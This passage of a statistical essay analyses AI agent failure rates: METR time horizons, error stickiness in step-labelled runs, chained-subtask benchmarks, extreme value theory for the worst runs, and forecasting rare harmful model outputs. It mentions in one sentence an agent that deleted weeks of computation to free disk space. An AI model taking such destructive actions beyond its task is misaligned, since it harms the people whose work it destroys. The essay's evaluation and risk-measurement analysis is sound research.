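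Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI models. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rises steadily outside that range. A hazard calculated per minute of human time will therefore seem to drop between 2 and 30 minutes, whatever happens inside a run.

Errors in the recorded task lengths flatten the curve further. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take between one third and three times a task's true length. Adjusting for this noise shortened the 50% horizon from the Weibull fit for Opus 4.6 by 39% and lengthened the 80% horizon by 9%. These changes imply that the fit's shape parameter rises from about 0.50 to 0.66, so noisy timing accounts for part of the apparent fall in the model's hazard, although Barry stresses that the adjustment is very uncertain. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*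 (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) found that a systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would hardly change the rate at which they double.

### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs can help separate differences between tasks from changes in the hazard within a task. If every task has a constant hazard, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of an equally hard two-hour task, so the chance that both short runs succeed should equal the two-hour success rate. In the example above, this chance is the average of 0.92² and 0.25², or 45%, which matches the two-hour row. If hazards fell within each task, the chance of two short successes would be lower than the two-hour success rate, and if hazards rose, it would be higher.

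Zhao applied this test to two releases of METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model in the main analyses. Double successes were common enough to suggest a rising hazard for all five leading models in the older release and nine of ten in the newer one. When Zhao limited the newer release to tasks that METR had timed with actual people, they no longer suggested a rising hazard for any of the ten.

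Dependence between runs can also make the hazard appear to rise. For example, runs launched together will succeed and fail together more often if they share a faulty server. Zhao therefore also compared only runs launched at different times. All five leading models in the older release still showed a rising hazard, as did three of the five in the newer release that had enough data. These comparisons cannot remove the effect of a condition that persists across launches.

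### Longer tasks are not longer runs of the same task

All these analyses treat a four-hour task as a one-hour task that continues for three more hours, but METR's data contain no pairs of tasks related in this way. The tasks differ in content as well as length, and the data include only one result at the end of each run, with no record of the agent's individual steps.

Zhao tested the open model Qwen3-8B on 100 chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer depended on the one before. The model attempted each chain eight times at 24 steps and eight times at 48, and the first 24 steps were identical in both versions. It got all of those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued. In a second experiment, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% in the short version and 13.4% in the long one. Another open model, gpt-oss-20b,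 had a success rate on the first 48 steps that fell by 32 percentage points when the task grew from 48 steps to 96.

Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads). Arithmetic chains are much simpler than agent tasks, so the size of the effect may differ on agent tasks. But the experiments show that a long task can be harder from an early step, and this alone makes the success rate fall faster as tasks get longer. An analyst who attributes the decline to what happens during a run will then overestimate how steeply the hazard rises.

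Zhao proves that as long as success falls with task length, an analyst can draw one survival curve through the results and treat every short task as the beginning of a longer one, even if the early steps of long tasks are harder. Better curve fitting therefore cannot show whether short tasks are as hard as the beginnings of long ones. To test that, researchers need to record whether each run is still correct at a fixed point, on tasks that begin the same way.

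METR has since extended its measurements in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such tasks can help show which curve fits better at long task lengths, but they can't show how the hazard changes within a run unless the same task also comes in shorter versions.

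### Chains of subtasks

APIFlow-Bench, which tests agents in simulated web services, comes closer to this design. Wan and colleagues built chains of up to twenty subtasks, with each subtask starting from the state left by the earlier ones. They also gave agents every subtask separately. The services and tools therefore stay the same as the chain gets longer, although the final subtask changes.

To predict success under independence, the researchers multiplied the success rates on the separate subtasks. They did this for each model in each simulated world, so that differences between models or worlds would not create a gap by themselves. They then averaged over 19 models and nine worlds, leaving out two worlds in which no model passed the longest chain.

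| Subtasks in the chain | Predicted success | Observed success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.4% | 84.3% |
| 20 | 41.4% | 74.4% |

The agreement at two subtasks is weaker support for independence than it looks, because large errors in individual worlds cancel out in the average. At twenty subtasks, agents succeed far more often than predicted under independence. Wan and colleagues offer positive dependence as one explanation, since it raises the chance of a flawless run. A model that handles the early subtasks in a world tends to handle the later ones too, so failures are concentrated in fewer runs.

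Their other explanation is the grading. An agent passes a chain if its final answer, the final state, and the earlier results that later ones depend on are all correct. It doesn't have to do everything that the subtasks required when they were separate. Runs that passed a twenty-subtask chain used a median of 14 tool calls, fewer than one per subtask, so many of them must have skipped or combined some of the work.

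This considerably weakens the case for dependence. The predicted 41.4% corresponds to an average success rate of about 95.7% per subtask. If passing a chain required only seven subtasks, independent failures would give a success rate of about 73%, close to the observed 74.4%. Lenient grading could therefore account for nearly the whole gap between the predicted and observed rates. Nobody has measured how many subtasks a chain effectively requires, so the results don't show how much of the gap dependence might explain.

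Failures were concentrated in two of the nine worlds. Agents passed the longest chain only 4% and 18% of the time in those two, which implies a pass rate of about 92% across the other seven. In most of the failures in the two difficult worlds, the agent brought the simulated service to the correct final state but then submitted an answer that the grader rejected. Because this happened across many models, the cause is more likely to be something about those two tasks or their answer format than errors that build up within a run.

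A fair test of independence would grade each subtask in the chain by the same rules used when an agent does it alone. Wan and colleagues published 44,362 transcripts, so other researchers could do this for at least the subtasks the agents attempted.

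## Evidence from runs labelled step by step

A success rate doesn't show where errors fall within a run, so researchers have to label every step to find out whether one wrong step makes the next more likely. The main set of such labels comes from the 2,518 runs that Rahman and colleagues collected to build TRAVERSE, a benchmark for locating agents' mistakes. As mentioned earlier, errors are 11 to 14 times as likely after a wrong step as after a right one. This stickiness makes bad runs more common but is too weak to produce the most extreme ones, and some of it may come from differences between runs or from the labelling itself.

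### What the labels record

The collection contains 1,851 computer-use runs, in which agents work in a Linux terminal, 565 software engineering runs, in which they fix reported problems in real code, and 102 bioinformatics runs. Two annotators independently looked for the first wrong step in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The two annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.77 on whether a run contained a wrong step and 0.73 on which step came first. Rahman and colleagues took the labels for later wrong steps from existing collections, then checked and standardised them, but only for software engineering and computer use. The agreement figures do not cover these later labels.

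Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a wrong step. The rate was 72% in software engineering and 19% in computer use. Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap to feedback, since a failing test can expose a coding error that the agent overlooked. In both domains, agents that noticed their mistake recovered about as often as agents that did not.

A run can also fail with no step labelled wrong. This happened in 588 runs, or 43% of all failures, and Rahman and colleagues describe these failures as building up gradually, with no decisive mistake. The failure rates calculated from their counts are 42% for runs with no step labelled wrong and 69.5% for runs with at least one. A severity score based on the number of wrong steps will therefore miss many failures.

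### A Markov chain from the measured rates

In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a right step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. These rates supply u (after a right step) and v (after a wrong step) for the two-state Markov chain described earlier. In the long run, streaks of errors begin as often as they end, so the share of wrong steps $\pi$ satisfies

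$$(1-\pi)\,u=\pi\,(1-v), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \pi=\frac{u}{1-v+u}.$$

A streak continues with probability v at each step, so its average length is 1/(1−v). The earlier formula for sticky errors gives the increase in variance.

| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run share of wrong steps | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Average streak of wrong steps | 1.7 steps | 2.4 steps |
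| Variance of the error count multiplied by | 2.2 | 3.2 |

The variance grows more here than in the earlier example, where it rose by only 22% because the agent erred at just 1% of its steps. Annotators labelled 4.3% of steps wrong in software engineering and 10.9% in computer use, close to the calculated shares. This agreement checks the arithmetic but is not evidence for the chain, because streaks begin about as often as they end in any long record.

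A 200-step run at the software engineering rates averages about ten wrong steps. If errors were independent at the same average rate, 0.16% of runs would have twenty or more. With the measured stickiness, 2.5% would, about fifteen times as many. Stickiness alone is therefore enough to explain a few such runs among several hundred. But the chance of forty or more wrong steps is about one in a million, because streaks of errors last less than two steps on average and very rarely add up to a fifth of a long run.

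In the computer-use chain, about 1 in 130 streaks of wrong steps reaches ten steps. One agent spent 81 turns waiting for Alex Turner. If each of those turns counted as wrong, the chance of a streak that long would be below 1 in $10^{18}$, so ordinary stickiness could not explain that run either.

### Why pooled rates can mislead

Rahman and colleagues calculated their rates by pooling steps from many runs. Errors can cluster in pooled data because some tasks are hard or some runs are bad, even if no error causes another. Suppose that 92% of runs have a 1% chance of error at every step, the other 8% have a 50% chance, and steps are independent within each run. In the pooled data, 3.1% of steps after a right step are wrong, compared with 41% of steps after a wrong one, because a wrong step probably comes from one of the bad 8% of runs. These rates are almost identical to the measured ones for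 software engineering, even though an error in this model doesn't make the next step in the run any more likely to be wrong.

The two explanations make very different predictions about extremes. Under the mixture, about 8% of 200-step runs would have forty or more wrong steps, compared with one in a million under the chain. An analyst who knows only the pooled rates can't tell which prediction to use.

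More runs are clean (free of wrong steps) than the chain predicts. At the average run length of about 30 steps, the chain predicts that 40% of software engineering runs and 18% of computer-use runs are clean, but the actual shares are 54% and 55%. Part of the gap arises because run lengths vary and short runs are often clean. In computer use, however, the chain predicts that even a 15-step run would be clean only 44% of the time. The computer-use runs that do contain errors have 7.5 on average, while the chain predicts about four, so errors are concentrated in fewer runs than the chain predicts. For software engineering, the mixture predicts 68% clean runs. The actual 54% lies between the two models' predictions, so both stickiness and differences between runs may contribute.

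Controlling for task difficulty has reversed at least one other finding about agents, the widely reported link between longer runs and failure. Mehtiyev and Assunção found this in a study of 9,374 runs, cited in *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026).

The labelling itself may add stickiness. Rahman and colleagues used a collection described in *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026). Its annotators worked backwards from the failing test, asking at each point which earlier step had led to the error, and marked ambiguous steps as wrong. When the researchers turned the collection into a benchmark, they selected long runs with "clear failure cascades". This procedure favours linked errors. Rahman and colleagues' rule also has an opposite effect, because reading a file never counts as an error. A confused agent that alternates between wrong edits and file reading will therefore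 appear to recover at every other step.

### Separating sticky errors from bad runs

Comparing steps within the same run controls for hard tasks and broken tools, which affect both sides of the comparison equally, but a direct comparison is biased. Suppose a run has 30 steps, six of them wrong, in random order. After a wrong step, five of the other 29 steps are wrong, so the next step has a 17% chance of being wrong. After a right step, six of the other 29 are wrong, so the chance is 21%. An analyst would conclude that errors make further errors less likely, although the order is random.

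Shuffling avoids this bias. The analyst keeps the number of wrong steps in each run fixed, rearranges their positions at random thousands of times, and counts how often two wrong steps are adjacent. If steps within a run are independent and equally risky, every order is equally likely, whatever the run's error rate. With k wrong steps among T, the expected number of adjacent pairs is

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{T}.$$

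Six wrong steps placed at random among 30 form one adjacent pair on average. Two separate blocks of three would contain four such pairs, and only about 1 random order in 390 has at least that many. One run like this may be a coincidence, but an excess of adjacent pairs across hundreds of runs is strong evidence that errors cluster within runs.

Shuffling misses any cause that raises the error rate equally at every step, because the order of errors stays random however many the run contains. Such a cause can instead be detected from how much the number of errors varies between runs. Shuffling can also mislead when an agent loses track of its task halfway through a run, because its errors will cluster in the second half even if none of them causes the next. Shuffling positions only within short stretches of each run reduces this problem.

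A regression can estimate both effects together. Let $Y_{i,t}$ be 1 if step t of run i is wrong and 0 otherwise, and write

$$\log\frac{P(Y_{i,t}=1)}{P(Y_{i,t}=0)}=\mu+a_i+b\,Y_{i,t-1}.$$

The run-level effect $a_i$ allows some runs to be worse than others throughout, and the lag term b measures how much a wrong step raises the chance of an error at the next step in the same run. If the pooled stickiness came entirely from bad runs, b would be close to zero and the $a_i$ would vary widely. When several runs attempt the same task, the analyst can add a task effect to separate hard tasks from runs that went badly for other reasons. Zhao, in the analysis of METR's repeated runs discussed earlier, notes that econometricians similarly observe the same unit more than once to separate true dependence on the past from fixed differences between units.

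The lag term can still absorb a cause that begins partway through a run, but comparing steps further apart can help reveal it. In the computer-use chain, the correlation is 0.53 between neighbouring steps and 0.04 between steps five apart. If the correlation in the labels were still near 0.5 at five steps apart, dependence on the previous step alone could not explain it. Rahman and colleagues have released step-level labels for their benchmark, so other researchers can run all of these tests.

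### Early errors and late symptoms

Other labels suggest that errors often have effects that last much longer than two steps. Rahman and colleagues had an AI model classify each error as fresh or as a consequence of an earlier one. The share of fresh errors fell from 58% in the first third of the run to 46% in the middle and 39% in the last third. The chain does not predict this decline, because its streaks are so short that new ones account for a constant share of all errors after the first few steps. The classification is uncertain, however. A second AI model agreed with the first only moderately (kappa of 0.64), and the first may have classified more late errors as consequences simply because more errors came before them.

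Zhao and colleagues studied how failures develop in 1,794 runs by coding agents on 89 terminal tasks, covering seven models and three sets of agent software. An AI model drafted the labels, and two people reviewed each failed run and settled its final labels. In the 1,184 failed runs, the median decisive error came at step 7. By about step 12, half of these runs had passed the point after which the annotators saw no recovery, and the first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16. In one run, a command to enter a project's folder failed at step 2 without printing an error. The agent assumed it had worked and built a website in the wrong place, and nothing looked wrong until step 23.

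Decisive errors would tend to come early even if every step were equally risky, so an early median does not show that early steps are riskier. The failed runs had a median length of 27 steps. If each step in a run of that length had an 8% chance of being the decisive error, about half of these errors would come within the first seven or eight steps. How long the consequences lasted is more informative. In 31% of failed runs, the decisive error was an unverified assumption that later steps relied on. In 24% of failed runs, the agent spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong problem, for a median of 21 steps. A false premise of this kind acts as a shared cause that begins partway through a run.

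In 71% of the successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. The study does not independently confirm TRAVERSE, because 71% of the study's runs come from Li and colleagues' collection, which also supplied runs to TRAVERSE.

Wang and colleagues found a similar delay in 95 failed multi-agent runs annotated by an AI model. The original fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the visible failure followed after another 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in most of these no agent acted on it.

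Such delays make the labels harder to trust, because an annotator may mark the step where the trouble became visible instead of the one where it began. *TrajAudit* (2026) describes an automated diagnosis tool with this bias. Of the tool's wrong choices, 81% came after the step that human annotators had marked, and the average delay was 14.5 steps.

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the steps labelled as mistakes lowered the agent's chance of success. They restarted a coding agent from intermediate steps of 47 of the agent's failed runs, more than 15,000 times in total, and recorded how often it succeeded. Four AI judges, following Rahman and colleagues' rule, gave 162 labels for the first mistake in these runs. For 107 of the labels, the agent's measured chance of success was no lower after the marked step than before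 it. The same was true of a human annotator's labels in five of the ten cases tested. Small drops could have been missed, since most estimates used as few as 16 restarts. But about two thirds of the judges' labels were in runs where no single drop accounted for half of the total loss, which fits Rahman and colleagues' finding that many failures have no decisive mistake.

### Measuring meltdowns

Khanal and colleagues tried to detect a more dramatic change, which they call a meltdown. An agent in meltdown stops making coherent progress and begins to loop, contradict itself or invent the results of its actions. Their detector looks at the last five tool calls and calculates the entropy of the tools used,

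$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of calls that went to tool i. It reports a meltdown when H rises above 1.711 bits. On tasks that take a person at least two hours, it flagged 19% of runs by DeepSeek V3, typically around step 17, and 13% of runs by MiniMax M2.5, around step 24. For the other eight models, the rate was at most 4%.

These figures are weak evidence of collapse. With five calls, the entropy exceeds 1.711 bits only if the agent has used at least four different tools, which may be sensible. An agent that repeats one call has zero entropy, so the detector misses the looping that the definition includes. The test software also stopped any run in which the agent made the same call three times within six steps, so loops had little chance to develop. Khanal and colleagues set the threshold automatically from 1,590 short runs, and their table for the detector's precision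 and recall is still empty. The two models the detector flagged most often also earned the highest partial-credit scores on these long tasks. Khanal and colleagues suggest that capable models attempt ambitious strategies that sometimes spiral out of control, but the detector may just be picking up varied tool use.

They also cite early failures as a "direct fingerprint" of correlated errors. The share of GLM-4.5 Air runs that ended before completing the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on the longest ones. This could happen without correlation between steps, because the first subtask of a long task may be harder. To test for correlation, researchers would need to label the steps within those runs and compare runs of the same task.

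## Extreme value analysis of the worst runs

Labelling every step of a run is slow, and annotators often disagree about where a run went wrong. A severity score is only one number per run, so an operator can collect scores from thousands of runs and study the worst of them. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that estimates how likely extreme outcomes are, including ones worse than any on record. Coles (2001), in *An Introduction to Statistical Modeling of Extreme Values*, gives the example of designing a sea wall to last 100 years from only ten years of sea-level data. An operator who has tested an agent on a thousand tasks and is about to run it on a million faces a similar problem. The operator can use the theory to show that the worst runs are more severe, or come closer together, than an assumed model allows. But a high chance of enormous losses is not by itself evidence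 that steps are dependent.

### The worst of many runs

Let F(z) be the probability that a run has a severity score of at most z, and let $M_n$ be the highest score among n runs. If the runs are independent, then

$$P(M_n\le z)=F(z)^n.$$

This is the independent-step model's formula with runs in place of steps. It is hard to use directly because nobody knows F exactly, and raising F to a large power magnifies small errors. If F(z) is 0.9999, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 runs all stay at or below z. If F(z) is 0.9998, the chance is only 14%, and an operator would need tens of thousands of runs to tell the two values apart.

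Fisher and Tippett (1928), in *Limiting forms of the frequency distribution of the largest or smallest member*, found that the details of F matter surprisingly little. After a suitable shift and change of scale, the distribution of the maximum can approach only three types of curve as n grows, if it approaches any. Boris Gnedenko completed the proof in 1943. One formula covers all three types:

$$G(z)=\exp\left\{-\left[1+\xi\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}.$$

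Here $\mu$ sets the location, $\sigma$ the scale, and $\xi$ the shape of the tail. If $\xi$ is positive (the Fréchet type), the tail is heavy, meaning that scores have no upper limit and the probability of exceeding a high score falls only as a power of that score. If $\xi$ is zero (the Gumbel type), the probability falls exponentially. If $\xi$ is negative (the Weibull type), there is a worst possible score.

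Only these types are possible because the largest of several batch maxima is also the maximum of all the runs. If a million runs are split into batches of a thousand, the worst run overall is the worst of the thousand batch maxima. So if the limiting curve describes the maximum of a large batch, the maximum of many draws from that curve must follow the same curve, apart from a shift and a change of scale, and only the family above has this property.

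### Excesses over a threshold

Keeping only the worst run of each batch wastes data, because the second-worst run of a bad week may be worse than anything in a quiet week. Analysts therefore usually keep every run whose score exceeds a high threshold u, and study the excess, Y = X − u, where X is the score. De Haan (1971), in *Weak Limits of Residual Life Times*, introduced the problem with a light bulb. Given that a bulb has already burned for t hours, how much longer will it last? De Haan and Balkema (1974), in *Residual life time at great age*, and Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, developed the threshold approach. For a high enough threshold, the excess approximately follows the generalized Pareto distribution:

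$$P(Y>y)=\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The shape $\xi$ is the same as in the formula for the maximum, but the scale $\sigma$ is different and depends on the threshold. According to Pickands, the condition the method relies on holds for all common continuous distributions.

When $\xi$ is zero, the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$, which is memoryless. A run that has already lost $1,000 has the same chance of losing another $100 as a run that has lost $500. Ord's constant hazard has the same property, with time in place of money. When $\xi$ is positive, the expected further loss grows with the loss so far. If $\xi$ is 1 or more, the expected excess is infinite, so the sample average does not converge however many runs the operator collects.

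The shape makes little difference to moderate excesses and an enormous difference to large ones.

| Tail shape | Excess above 2σ | Excess above 10σ | Excess above 20σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1 in 13 | never | never |
| 0 | 1 in 7 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 485 million |
| 0.2 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 243 | 1 in 3,125 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 36 | 1 in 121 |

### From severity scores to a return level

The analyst first chooses a severity score, preferably one without a cap, and then a threshold $u$. If $u$ is too low, the generalized Pareto formula may not apply, but if it is too high, few runs remain above it. To help choose $u$, the analyst can plot the average excess over $u$ against $u$. Where the formula holds, the plot should be a straight line with slope $\xi/(1-\xi)$.

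Coles applies this method to 48 years of daily rainfall. The plot looks stable only above 60 millimetres, but just six days were that wet, so Coles settles for a threshold of 30, which 152 of the 17,531 days exceeded. Coles then finds the scale and shape that make the observed excesses most likely, which are 7.44 and 0.184. An analyst can check the result by refitting at several higher thresholds, since the estimated shape should stay roughly constant if the formula applies.

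The last step is to extrapolate. If a share $\zeta$ of runs exceeds the threshold, then the level that one run in m exceeds, called the return level, is

$$x_m=u+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[(m\zeta)^{\xi}-1\right],$$

or $u+\sigma\log(m\zeta)$ if $\xi$ is zero. A return level is not a ceiling. Among m independent runs, there is a 63% chance that at least one exceeds it.

The estimated 100-year rainfall level is 106 millimetres. The usual symmetric 95% confidence interval runs from 66 to 147, but rainfall exceeded the lower end on six days in the 48 years. An interval calculated directly from the likelihood runs from 82 to 186. The symmetric interval is misleading because the data rule out low values much more firmly than high ones.

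Suppose that 5% of an agent's runs lose more than $100, and that the excess losses have a scale of $50. One run in 100,000 will then lose more than $526 if the shape is 0, about $1,220 if it is 0.2, and about $3,750 if it is 0.4. If the shape is 0.2 but an operator assumes an exponential tail (shape 0), they would expect a loss above $1,220 about once in 100 billion runs instead of once in 100,000.

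The shape is hard to estimate, however. With k exceedances, its standard error is approximately

$$\frac{1+\xi}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

For the rainfall data, the rule gives 0.096, close to the 0.101 that Coles reports. For daily changes in the Dow Jones index, with only 37 exceedances and an estimated shape of 0.288, it gives 0.21, compared with a reported 0.258. The rule's values are therefore somewhat too low in small samples.

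If the true shape is 0, 100 exceedances give a standard error of 0.1, so an estimate of 0.2 lies two standard errors away. Telling 0.2 from 0 therefore takes about 100 exceedances, or 2,000 runs at a 5% threshold. But if the true shape is 0.2, an operator with that many runs would detect the difference only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 220 exceedances, or 4,400 runs.

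### Bad runs that arrive together

These calculations assume independent runs. If a faulty release or a broken server ruins several runs in a row, the bad runs arrive in clusters. Coles explains that the three limiting types still apply to a dependent series, provided that its behaviour is stable over time and that extreme values far apart are nearly independent. Dependence changes only the effective number of runs:

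$$P(M_n\le z)\approx F(z)^{\theta n}.$$

The extremal index $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1. For very high thresholds, it is approximately one divided by the average number of exceedances in a cluster.

In an example from Coles, each value in a series is the larger of a new random number and a times the previous random number, where a is between 0 and 1. The extremal index $\theta$ is 1/(1+a). When a is 1, every very large number appears twice in succession, so $\theta$ is 1/2. Disastrous runs would pair up similarly if the damage from one also ruined the next, perhaps through leftover files.

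Dependence between runs lowers the typical maximum. Suppose one run in 10,000 exceeds some severe level, and an operator watches 10,000 runs. If the runs are independent, there is a 37% chance that none exceeds the level. If bad runs arrive in clusters of five on average, $\theta$ is 0.2 and the chance is 82%. The average number of bad runs is still one, but when one occurs, about four more come with it. A month without bad runs is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be if runs were independent. Dependence between steps makes flawless runs more common in the same way.

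Clustering also affects the estimate of the tail shape, because five exceedances from one broken server provide less information than five separate ones. Analysts usually correct for this by declustering. They group neighbouring exceedances, keep only the worst run in each group, and fit the generalized Pareto distribution to these cluster maxima. A simple rule ends a cluster once r runs in a row fall below the threshold. In a worked example on squared financial returns from *Statistical Inference for Extremes of Stationary Processes*, declustering reduces 429 exceedances to 134 clusters, which gives an extremal index of 0.31. The estimated shape is 0.653, with a standard error of 0.152. Treating all 429 exceedances as independent would give a standard error of only about 0.08.

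The choice of r is partly arbitrary. For winter temperatures in Wooster, Ohio, Coles obtains extremal indices from 0.16 to 0.42, depending on r and the threshold. But his estimates of the temperature expected once in 100 years only range from 25.7 to 27.7 degrees Fahrenheit below zero. So an operator can sometimes trust a return level even when the estimate of clustering is unreliable.

Ferro and Segers (2003), in *Inference for clusters of extreme values*, avoid choosing r in advance by estimating the extremal index from the gaps between exceedances. For high thresholds, a share $1-\theta$ of the gaps are very short, because they lie within clusters, and the rest follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $1/\theta$ times the overall average gap. If T is the number of runs from one exceedance to the next, these facts imply that

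$$\theta\approx\frac{2\,(\text{mean of }T)^2}{\text{mean of }T^2}.$$

When there is no clustering, the gaps are exponentially distributed, the mean of $T^2$ is twice the squared mean, and the formula gives 1. Clustering produces many short gaps and a few very long ones, which increases the mean of $T^2$ relative to the squared mean and lowers $\theta$. The analyst can then treat the longest gaps, roughly a fraction $\theta$ of all gaps, as the breaks between clusters. Ferro and Segers also resample the data to measure how uncertain the results are.

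A low extremal index does not show why bad runs cluster. If an operator schedules all the hardest tasks on Fridays, bad runs will cluster even if no run affects another. An index of 1 does not prove independence either. Coles notes that neighbouring values can have a correlation arbitrarily close to 1 while the extremal index is still 1.

### Clusters of steps inside a run

An analyst can also calculate an extremal index for the steps within one run if each step has a graded score, such as its cost in dollars. This index measures whether expensive steps come in bursts, while the tail shape across runs measures how quickly the probability of larger totals falls. An agent that wastes money in short bursts in every run, so that its totals are all similar, has a lower extremal index than an agent whose expensive steps are isolated but have no limit on their cost. The second agent has the heavier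 tail across runs.

The theory also fits the steps within a run less well than it fits whole runs. It requires extremes that are far apart to be nearly independent, but a tool that stays broken for a whole run makes even distant steps dependent on each other. Right-or-wrong labels, such as those in TRAVERSE, can't be analyzed at higher and higher thresholds, so the average length of an error streak is a simpler measure of clustering for them.

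### Difficulties with agent data

Counts of failed steps are a poor severity score for this kind of analysis. The theory covers a heavy or exponential tail only if the chance of a score of at least t and the chance of a score above t become almost equal as t grows. De Haan proved this for the exponential case. Poisson counts fail the condition because each additional failure makes the remaining tail many times smaller. In the 200-step agent with independent steps, for example, ten or more failures are almost six times as likely as eleven or more.

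As a result, the maximum falls on a few whole numbers instead of following a smooth curve. In 25,000 runs of this agent, the highest failure count is nine or ten about 84% of the time. As the number of runs grows, the maximum of a Poisson count keeps jumping between neighbouring whole numbers, while the maximum of this agent's binomial count eventually reaches 200 and stays there, so neither converges to one of the three standard extreme value distributions.

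Some scores are capped, such as Rabanser and colleagues' safety score, and many benchmarks also impose a cap by stopping a run after a fixed number of steps or dollars. The worst runs then pile up at the cap, so a negative shape parameter estimated from them reflects the cap, not a limit on harm in actual use.

Even for a suitable score, the limiting shape may be a poor guide at realistic thresholds. Fisher and Tippett found that maxima from a normal distribution approach their limit with "extreme slowness". The limiting shape is zero both for normal losses and for losses whose logarithm is normal with a standard deviation of 1. But at the level that 5% of values exceed, the normal tail resembles one with a shape of about −0.2, and the lognormal tail resembles one with a shape of about 0.28. A positive estimate from 2,000 runs therefore doesn't establish how the tail behaves far beyond the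 data.

Few existing collections contain enough runs for this analysis. APIFlow-Bench has 55 runs per model on its longest tasks, so a 5% threshold leaves about three exceedances. The 2,518 runs behind TRAVERSE would give about 126, but if we set a separate threshold for each domain, software engineering would have only 28 and bioinformatics five. Pooling the domains increases the sample but mixes tasks that may have different tails.

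Mixing can create a heavy tail even if no single task has one. Suppose that the excess losses on each task are exponential with rate $\lambda$, and that the rate varies between tasks according to a gamma distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Averaging over the tasks gives

$$P(Y>y)=E\left[e^{-\lambda y}\right]=\left(1+\frac{y}{\beta}\right)^{-\alpha},$$

which is exactly the generalized Pareto distribution with shape $1/\alpha$. A shape of 0.2 appears if the rates have a standard deviation equal to 45% of their mean. This resembles the way a mixture of constant hazards produces a falling one.

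### Why a heavy tail does not show dependence

One step with very unequal consequences can produce a heavy tail even when all tasks are alike and all steps are independent. Suppose that each of 200 steps fails 1% of the time, and that each failure costs more than x dollars with probability $1/x^2$, for x of at least 1. The average cost of a failure is $2, but the tail shape is 0.5. For large losses, the total cost of a run is nearly always due to a single enormous failure, so

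$$P(\text{total}>x)\approx 200\times 0.01\times\frac{1}{x^2}=\frac{2}{x^2}.$$

About one run in 5,000 loses more than $100. If the cost of each failure were exponentially distributed with the same $2 average, fewer than one run in a trillion would lose that much. The pattern of failures is the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the distribution of costs. The agent that deleted weeks of computation to free disk space is also an example of a large loss from a single failure, since one command did nearly all the damage.

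Conversely, strong dependence need not produce a heavy tail. In the earlier two-group example, a shared cause makes bad runs much more common, but these runs rarely have far more than their average of 21 failures, and none can have more than 200.

An investigator can look for grouped failures by splitting the loss in each of the worst runs among its steps. If one step usually accounts for most of the loss, the worst runs provide little evidence about whether failures at different steps are dependent. If the losses are spread over many steps, grouped failures become a more plausible explanation, although a hard task or a high failure rate could also produce this pattern.

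### Forecasting rare failures of language models

Researchers have already applied extreme value theory to language models, mostly to single queries (requests to a model) instead of long runs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, score each query by its elicitation probability p, the chance that a response to it shows some harmful behaviour. This probability can be informative even if no harmful response appears in testing. Their Gumbel-tail method converts p into the score

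$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

and assumes that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above $\psi$ falls along a straight line, $a\psi+b$. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set. The score that one query in n exceeds is then forecast by $-(\log n+b)/a$.

For example, suppose the riskiest 1% of queries have probabilities above one in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% have probabilities above about 1 in 4,400. Extending the line gives a probability of 0.6% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 4.6% for the riskiest in 100,000. Using a straight line fixes the tail shape of $\psi$ at zero instead of estimating it. This is a strong assumption, but ten scores are too few to estimate the shape, since the standard error would be about 0.3.

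Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new queries. They compared the results with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

| | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
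| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The Gumbel-tail forecasts had an average error of 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, and 72% of them were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The average error was only 0.17 powers of ten when the researchers measured p on a newer model by sampling many complete responses and checking them for a keyword.

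The method assumes that test queries and later queries are independent draws from the same distribution. To calculate the chance of at least one harmful response, Jones and colleagues also multiply over queries:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

This allows each query to have its own risk but treats the responses as independent once those risks are known. The researchers note that real attackers may adapt their queries to the model, which would change the distribution.

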